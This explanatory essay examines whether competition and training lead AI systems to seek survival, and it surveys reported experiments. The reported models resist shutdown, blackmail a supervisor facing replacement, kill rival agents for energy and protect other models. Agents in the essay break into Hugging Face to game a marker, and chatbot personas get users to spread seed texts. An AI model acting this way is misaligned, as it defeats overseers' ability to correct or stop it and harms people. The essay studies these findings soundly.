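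Christiano had earlier given a reason to doubt that competition must have this result. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, whatever they want the future to contain. If he wanted to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wanted to fill it with copies of itself, he would first expand too, or cooperate with others to stop the rival, and spend his resources on happy people later. The two would then behave in much the same way, so selection would have few differences in behaviour to act on.

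Suppose one agent, a philanthropist, wants to build hospitals, and another, a copier, wants as many copies of itself as possible. Each starts with 100 units of wealth, earns 5 per cent a year and reinvests everything. After 100 years each has about 13,150 units and still owns half of the total, so nobody could tell from their accounts alone which one wanted hospitals.

If planners with different goals behave alike, a market can't eliminate the ones whose goals we like. In 2019 Christiano warned of a less hopeful consequence of the same premise, that a training score can't eliminate the ones whose goals we don't like.

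Christiano gave two reasons why selection has instead produced animals that seem to care mainly about themselves and their families. Animals mostly follow inherited appetites instead of working backwards from a distant outcome, and their children do not inherit their values reliably. A charitable foundation can't pass on its values reliably either, because it can grow only by hiring staff, whose own values gradually change what it does. Machines might escape both limits if they could plan far ahead and copy their values exactly.

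He concluded that selection would favour patience. Suppose 90 people in a hundred are impatient, and their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year because they spend the rest of their earnings on themselves. The other ten, nine patient altruists and one patient tyrant, reinvest everything at 5 per cent. If all start with equal wealth, after 200 years the altruists will own about 75 per cent of the total, the impatient majority about 16 per cent and the tyrant about 8 per cent. The altruists' and the tyrant's shares have both grown about eightfold, so the altruists still own nine times as much as the tyrant. The outcome therefore depends on which patient people there were at the start.

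Christiano was hopeful because he thought most people's long-term preferences are broadly altruistic. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, divides his argument into three premises: that people who care about the far future will have disproportionate influence over it, that those people share Christiano's values, and that if both are true, the future will be good by his standards. The paper challenges all three and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good.

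A 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Hammond and colleagues, shows that selection can have different effects on systems that start with different tendencies. Populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini played a repeated game in which individual and shared interests conflicted, and successful strategies could pass to the next generation. Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent. The models had similar capabilities, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that their dispositions affected the outcome. The experiment doesn't refute Christiano, because those versions are now old and the game did not require planning for a distant future.

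### Spending along the way

The example of the philanthropist and the copier assumes that the philanthropist builds no hospitals for a century. Suppose instead that it spends 2 per cent of its wealth on them each year, so that its wealth grows by 3 per cent while the copier's still grows by 5. After 100 years the philanthropist has about 1,920 units, or 13 per cent of the total. After 200 years it has built many hospitals, but it has only 2 per cent of the total and the copier has the rest.

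The philanthropist has to choose between hospitals now and influence later, but the copier doesn't face that choice if each new copy works and earns money. Making copies then both satisfies its goal and helps it grow, so it can pursue that goal every year without falling behind. Bostrom's worry therefore still applies, despite Christiano's argument, when the things we value can't be postponed, as music and friendship can't for people who will not live for 200 years.

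Waiting also makes sense only if the philanthropist can eventually build hospitals without losing influence. If the copier never stops growing, that time may never come. Some values rule out full reinvestment. An agent that wants an ancient forest left standing can't sell the timber to finance its own growth, even if its rival would. Patient agents with different goals may also have reason to take different risks, as in the betting robots example.

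A commenter on Christiano's 2013 post suggested that the planners with stable values that people manage to build in time might be too inefficient to compete with other designs. Suppose the philanthropist spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year checking that its copies still want hospitals, while the copier doesn't check at all. The philanthropist's wealth grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 5, and after 100 years it owns about 28 per cent of the total, even without building any hospitals. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory first. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle the transition to machine intelligence well, but put the probability below 90 per cent.

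The two agents could also agree to limit their growth. If the copier also gives up 2 per cent of its wealth each year, both grow at 3 per cent and each keeps half of the total, so the philanthropist can build hospitals every year without its share shrinking. But each must be able to check that the other is keeping the agreement, and everyone else must be bound by it. If a third agent started with one unit of wealth and reinvested everything at 5 per cent, it would overtake each of them after about 240 years.

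## What tests of current AI systems show about the source of survival behaviour

We invented the motives of the philanthropist and the copier, but researchers who threaten a real language model with shutdown have to infer its motives from what it does. Since 2025 they have reported models that got around a shutdown command, blackmailed a man who planned to switch them off, or killed a rival for its energy in a simulated world. Nobody has shown that these models descend from earlier ones that spread by resisting shutdown, so natural selection among machines is an unlikely explanation. The explanations researchers mostly discuss are planning towards a goal that somebody gave the model, reward during training, and imitation of human writing.

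### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an AI agent has the job of sorting a company's invoices. It reads an email saying the manager will shut it down at noon, before it can finish, and tries to stop her.

The AI may be resisting shutdown because it is planning towards the goal it was given. It can't sort invoices while it is off, just as the chess robot can't play chess. In that case, it should stop interfering if the manager waits until the last invoice is sorted, or if she makes clear that shutting down matters more than the invoices. Whether her email calls the shutdown "maintenance" or "death" should make no difference.

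Reward during training could also produce this behaviour. After a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, developers train it further by rewarding good results, often on problems that a program can mark. If they rewarded finished tasks and never rewarded stopping, the model may have learned to push past obstacles, such as a locked file or a shutdown. An instruction to accept shutdown might then work only partly, and models from companies with different training methods might behave differently.

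Alternatively, the agent may be imitating human writing, which has many characters who fight for their lives, some of them machines. It would then have indirectly picked up the writers' evolved wish to live. If so, an email that reads like a scene from a thriller should provoke more resistance than a dull one, and the agent might resist even if it had no invoices to sort.

These explanations can all be true at once. A model could learn from stories to resist shutdown, but do so only when it has a task to finish. The most useful experiments therefore change one factor at a time.

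### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes what he considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

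When the user told the models to comply with a shutdown request, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from this test. It covers a single harmless task, and he attributes most of the problem to Grok 4, which other researchers already consider unusually risky. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. But o3 and GPT-5 also resisted about nine times in ten unless told not to, and users won't always give that instruction.

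Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes 1,000 episodes for each version of the instructions. A shutdown partway through would prevent the model from submitting its answers. With no advance warning, the model immediately ran the command that would shut it down in only 7 per cent of episodes. It did not necessarily resist in the other 93 per cent, because the team counted any other response as non-compliance, including looking around the files.

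A warning that a shutdown message might come, and that the model must comply, raised compliance to 84 per cent. Some of the remaining failures were attempts to obey in which the model did nothing, mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown. Compliance rose to 100 per cent when the instructions explained that the model should keep running the command and that shutdown took priority over everything else. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate in that setting is unlikely to be above about 0.4 per cent. The same instructions removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 episodes each.

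In another version of the test, the models finished their maths before the shutdown message arrived. All three complied every time, even under the original, unclear instructions. This is what we would expect if the models were planning towards a goal they had been given, and it is hard to explain if they valued staying on for its own sake.

The team also told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied every time. They had added this threat to instructions that already produced perfect compliance, so the result shows that the threat did not override a clear instruction. It does not show whether the threat would have increased resistance when the instructions were unclear. The result therefore seems to be limited evidence against imitation, even though a threat of destruction might lead a model to imitate a story.

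Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than an innate "survival drive". A commenter under the post objected that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gives more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the team distinguished a model that resists shutdown because it would stop the current task from a model that training has made inclined to preserve itself in general. He thought only the first was needed to explain the results.

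Omohundro's argument also requires only that a system seek survival as a means to its other goals, and he accepted that people can explicitly counteract a drive. In the experiments, the user's instruction counteracted it almost completely. The results are therefore evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake, but they fit his decision-theoretic argument fairly well.

The test results fit a trained habit of finishing tasks almost as well as they fit planning. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply after a warning, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, so it may have been treating the message as another puzzle. Researchers could separate planning from habit by giving the model a task it can complete by shutting down, such as using as little electricity as possible. A planner would shut down at once, while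 a model with a habit of pushing past interruptions might not.

### Blackmail and replacement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that Claude 4 had blackmailed a fictional supervisor. The model could infer from emails that he planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies. The models had harmless business goals and could send emails on their own. They faced replacement by an updated version, a change in the company's direction that conflicted with their goal, or both. At least some models from every developer turned to harmful behaviour, such as blackmail or leaking secrets, when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goal. When they faced both problems, the leading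 models resorted to blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs, according to VentureBeat.

Either problem alone could also trigger the behaviour, as TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) explains. A conflict over goals fits the planning explanation, because a model that can't achieve its goal by permitted means may try others. The threat of replacement fits less well, because an updated model would presumably do the company's work at least as well as the old one. A planner would have a reason to object only if it doubted its successor or wanted to do the work itself, as with the chess robot offered a better successor. If neither was true of the model, the result suggests that its aversion to replacement came from something other than planning.

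Anthropic also found that models often disobeyed direct commands not to behave in these ways. In the maths test, by contrast, clear instructions removed nearly all the resistance. Those instructions specified which of two orders came first, whereas a command not to blackmail anyone does not change the model's goal or the problem it faces.

The models also differed greatly. In a version of the test in which the model could cause the death of a fictional man called Kyle, DeepSeek-R1 did so 94 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement, according to LawAI. Large models learn from similar text, so imitation alone can't easily explain this gap. It probably depends on what each company did with its model afterwards.

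In 2026 Anthropic said that the original source of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The later stage of training, in which developers reward good behaviour, "wasn't making it worse — but it also wasn't making it better", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, reward neither created the behaviour nor removed it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the model most likely learned it from science fiction, presumably stories like *Second Variety*, which features murderous robots.

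Attempts to remove survival behaviour provide evidence about its source. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe such attempts in *Teaching Claude Why*, on Anthropic's research blog. According to Anthropic's public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, training on situations very like the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's score on a separate set of alignment tests. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved its alignment, although neither resembled the tests. Showing the model examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and Anthropic had more success when it taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others.

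The fact that stories can change the behaviour makes it more plausible that stories caused it, but doesn't prove it, because they could also change behaviour that had another cause. A stronger test would train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text would leave out anything about machines that fight to survive, and then compare how often each resorted to blackmail. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the internet for its own model's behaviour, although it made the unflattering admission that later training did nothing to help.

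If Anthropic is right, the model learned its survival behaviour from what people have written about machines, which is different from absorbing people's own fear of death. Either of the older arguments could have influenced the model through that writing. An author might have imagined a robot that fights for its life because he thought machines would evolve, because he saw that a robot needs to be on to carry out its plans, or because the plot needed a villain.

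Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, including in its system cards, the safety reports published with new models. They looked for other kinds of misbehaviour in newer models and found some, but they warn against using the results to rank the models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, so a model that behaved well in every run could still misbehave up to about 16 per cent of the time. They had also searched for scenarios that made particular models fail, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

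### Agents that run out of energy

In the shutdown and blackmail tests, the models were given tasks. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models controlled agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used energy whether it moved or stayed still, gained energy from sources on the grid, and died when it had none left. The instructions explained these rules and listed the possible actions, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing other agents for their energy, but gave the agents no goal.

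In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source on the grid. An agent used one unit a step even when it stayed still, so one that killed the other at once could live about 20 steps longer. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. One agent that attacked wrote that it needed to act "to preserve my existence".

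Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's rate of attack fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but the percentages are all multiples of one sixth and the reported averages fit six trials for each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. A gap at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect.

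The sentence didn't change the rules about energy and death, so a planner would have little reason to behave differently. A model that imitates text might well behave differently, because a different opening makes different continuations likely. Masumori and Ikegami instead suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect genuine survival instincts, which the game setting failed to trigger. But an animal's hunger doesn't depend on how its situation is described, so an instinct that one sentence can mostly switch off would be unlike any animal's.

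They trace the behaviour to human writing, which they think carries habits of survival that evolution refined in us. This is an evolutionary version of the imitation explanation. They did not test it by changing what a model had read. A model might instead have guessed that it should try to win, because a list of rules about energy, death and killing looks like a game even without the extra sentence.

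In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told the agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the way was safe, but in only a third of trials when the agents had to cross a poison zone and were warned that entering it would soon kill them. The researchers conclude that self-preservation overrode the task. But an agent that expects to die on the way also expects to fail, so it loses nothing by staying out of the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went in, yet on average they got only about half as far north as on the safe route, which suggests that the poison usually killed them before they reached the treasure. A clearer test would be to tell the agents that they would live just long enough to pick up the treasure. An agent that cared only about the task would then go, so a refusal would point to a wish to live.

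Imitation may also explain why some models protect each other. Researchers at the University of California found models acting to prevent the shutdown of other models, which they call "peer preservation", and Fortune (2026) reported that this became more common when a model knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that models may copy a human instinct to protect loved ones, or even strangers. Planning explains this behaviour less easily, since another model's survival usually doesn't help with the task at hand. Nothing suggests that these models have been through the generations of selection that, under Hamilton's rule, lead animals to help relatives that carry the same genes.

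### Agents that gave up their own runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

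The agents were working on security exercises, each of which required breaking into a test program through one particular flaw. The exercises' creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved that way. Many agents with impossible exercises tried to get a passing mark by other means, and attacked Hugging Face in search of clues. METR found that they seemed mainly driven to understand how the automatic marker worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many were already confident that their exercise had no solution.

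The agents did not act as if they wanted above all to keep running. Some volunteered for experiments that risked wrecking their own exercise, and several crashed or ended their own runs to give the others information. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a larger budget. The volunteers sometimes had little to lose, because other agents sought out those with little of their budget left, but these sacrifices are still hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive.

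The agents seem to have cared more about the marks than the exercise. Their instructions said that only the intended flaw would count, so an agent planning towards its given goal would have had no reason to bypass the marker. We might expect agents to pursue marks by any means if training had rewarded high marks. This favours reward in training over planning towards the user's goal as the explanation for their behaviour, though the agents planned at length to get the mark.

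This conclusion can only be tentative, because METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. Agents on the board also took requests from each other, and one researcher noted that their training had included working with other agents, which might explain why so many joined in. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, including agents of a model that had taken part in the attack. It warned that these readers made mistakes and may have described the reasoning of the agents in the records too charitably.

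### Copying and inheritance

These tests would not show natural selection even if every model had resisted shutdown, because selection needs copies that differ and pass on their differences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether AI agents can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a model on it. An agent that could do all this unaided might spread outside human control, but a good score on such a test shows only an ability to copy.

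If two different models escaped and made exact copies of themselves, the one that copied itself faster would become more common, but neither would improve, as with most computer viruses.

In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, a population of agents run by GPT-4o-mini grew exponentially over 200 steps when energy was plentiful, although nobody had told the agents to reproduce. Most reproduced as soon as they had the required 150 units of energy, while others stored far more first. However, every agent ran on the same model, and Masumori and Ikegami don't report whether the offspring of agents that stored more energy did the same. The simulation therefore shows reproduction and variation but not heredity.

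People also copy text on behalf of chatbots. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described chatbot "personas" that talk about spirals and persuade their users to do things that help more such personas to "awaken". Users post passages, known as seeds and spores, that others can paste into their own chats. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes one user's complaint, "We are being used as copy and paste bots", and reports that the personas began to organise some kind of project in about 30 per cent of cases. Lopez thought many cases were fairly harmless to the user but most seemed parasitic.

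A reader of Lopez's post suggested that the users may think they are helping fellow sentient beings, which would make this misguided altruism rather than parasitism. The users' motive makes no difference to selection, because a text that spreads when readers pity its supposed author is still an active replicator in Dawkins's sense. The motive does affect whether "parasite" is the right word, since a parasite harms its host.

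*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. A commenter under it argues that the personas do not evolve by natural selection, because training produces their behaviour and copying a model's weights introduces no errors for selection to work on. This is a good argument about the models, but it doesn't settle whether the seed texts evolve this way, since people can shorten them or add to them and a chatbot can write new versions.

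Whether these changes are inherited is harder to establish. The personas closely resemble each other, but this is weak evidence of inheritance because the resemblance could come from the model itself. According to Gizmodo, Lopez found that the personas can appear in almost any chatbot, but that only OpenAI's GPT-4o produces them "out of nowhere". If GPT-4o tends to talk about spirals whatever anyone pastes in, two personas can resemble each other without either having inherited anything from the other.

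An experiment could check whether a persona's seed text passes on the habit of asking users to spread it. Researchers could take one seed from a persona that constantly asks and another from a persona that never does, and paste each into 100 new chats with the same model. If 70 of the chats with the first seed and 30 of those with the second produce personas that ask users to spread them, the trait passes through the text, and selection could make it more common. If the figure is 50 for both, the trait comes from the model, and the personas will not become better at spreading however many people pass the seeds on.
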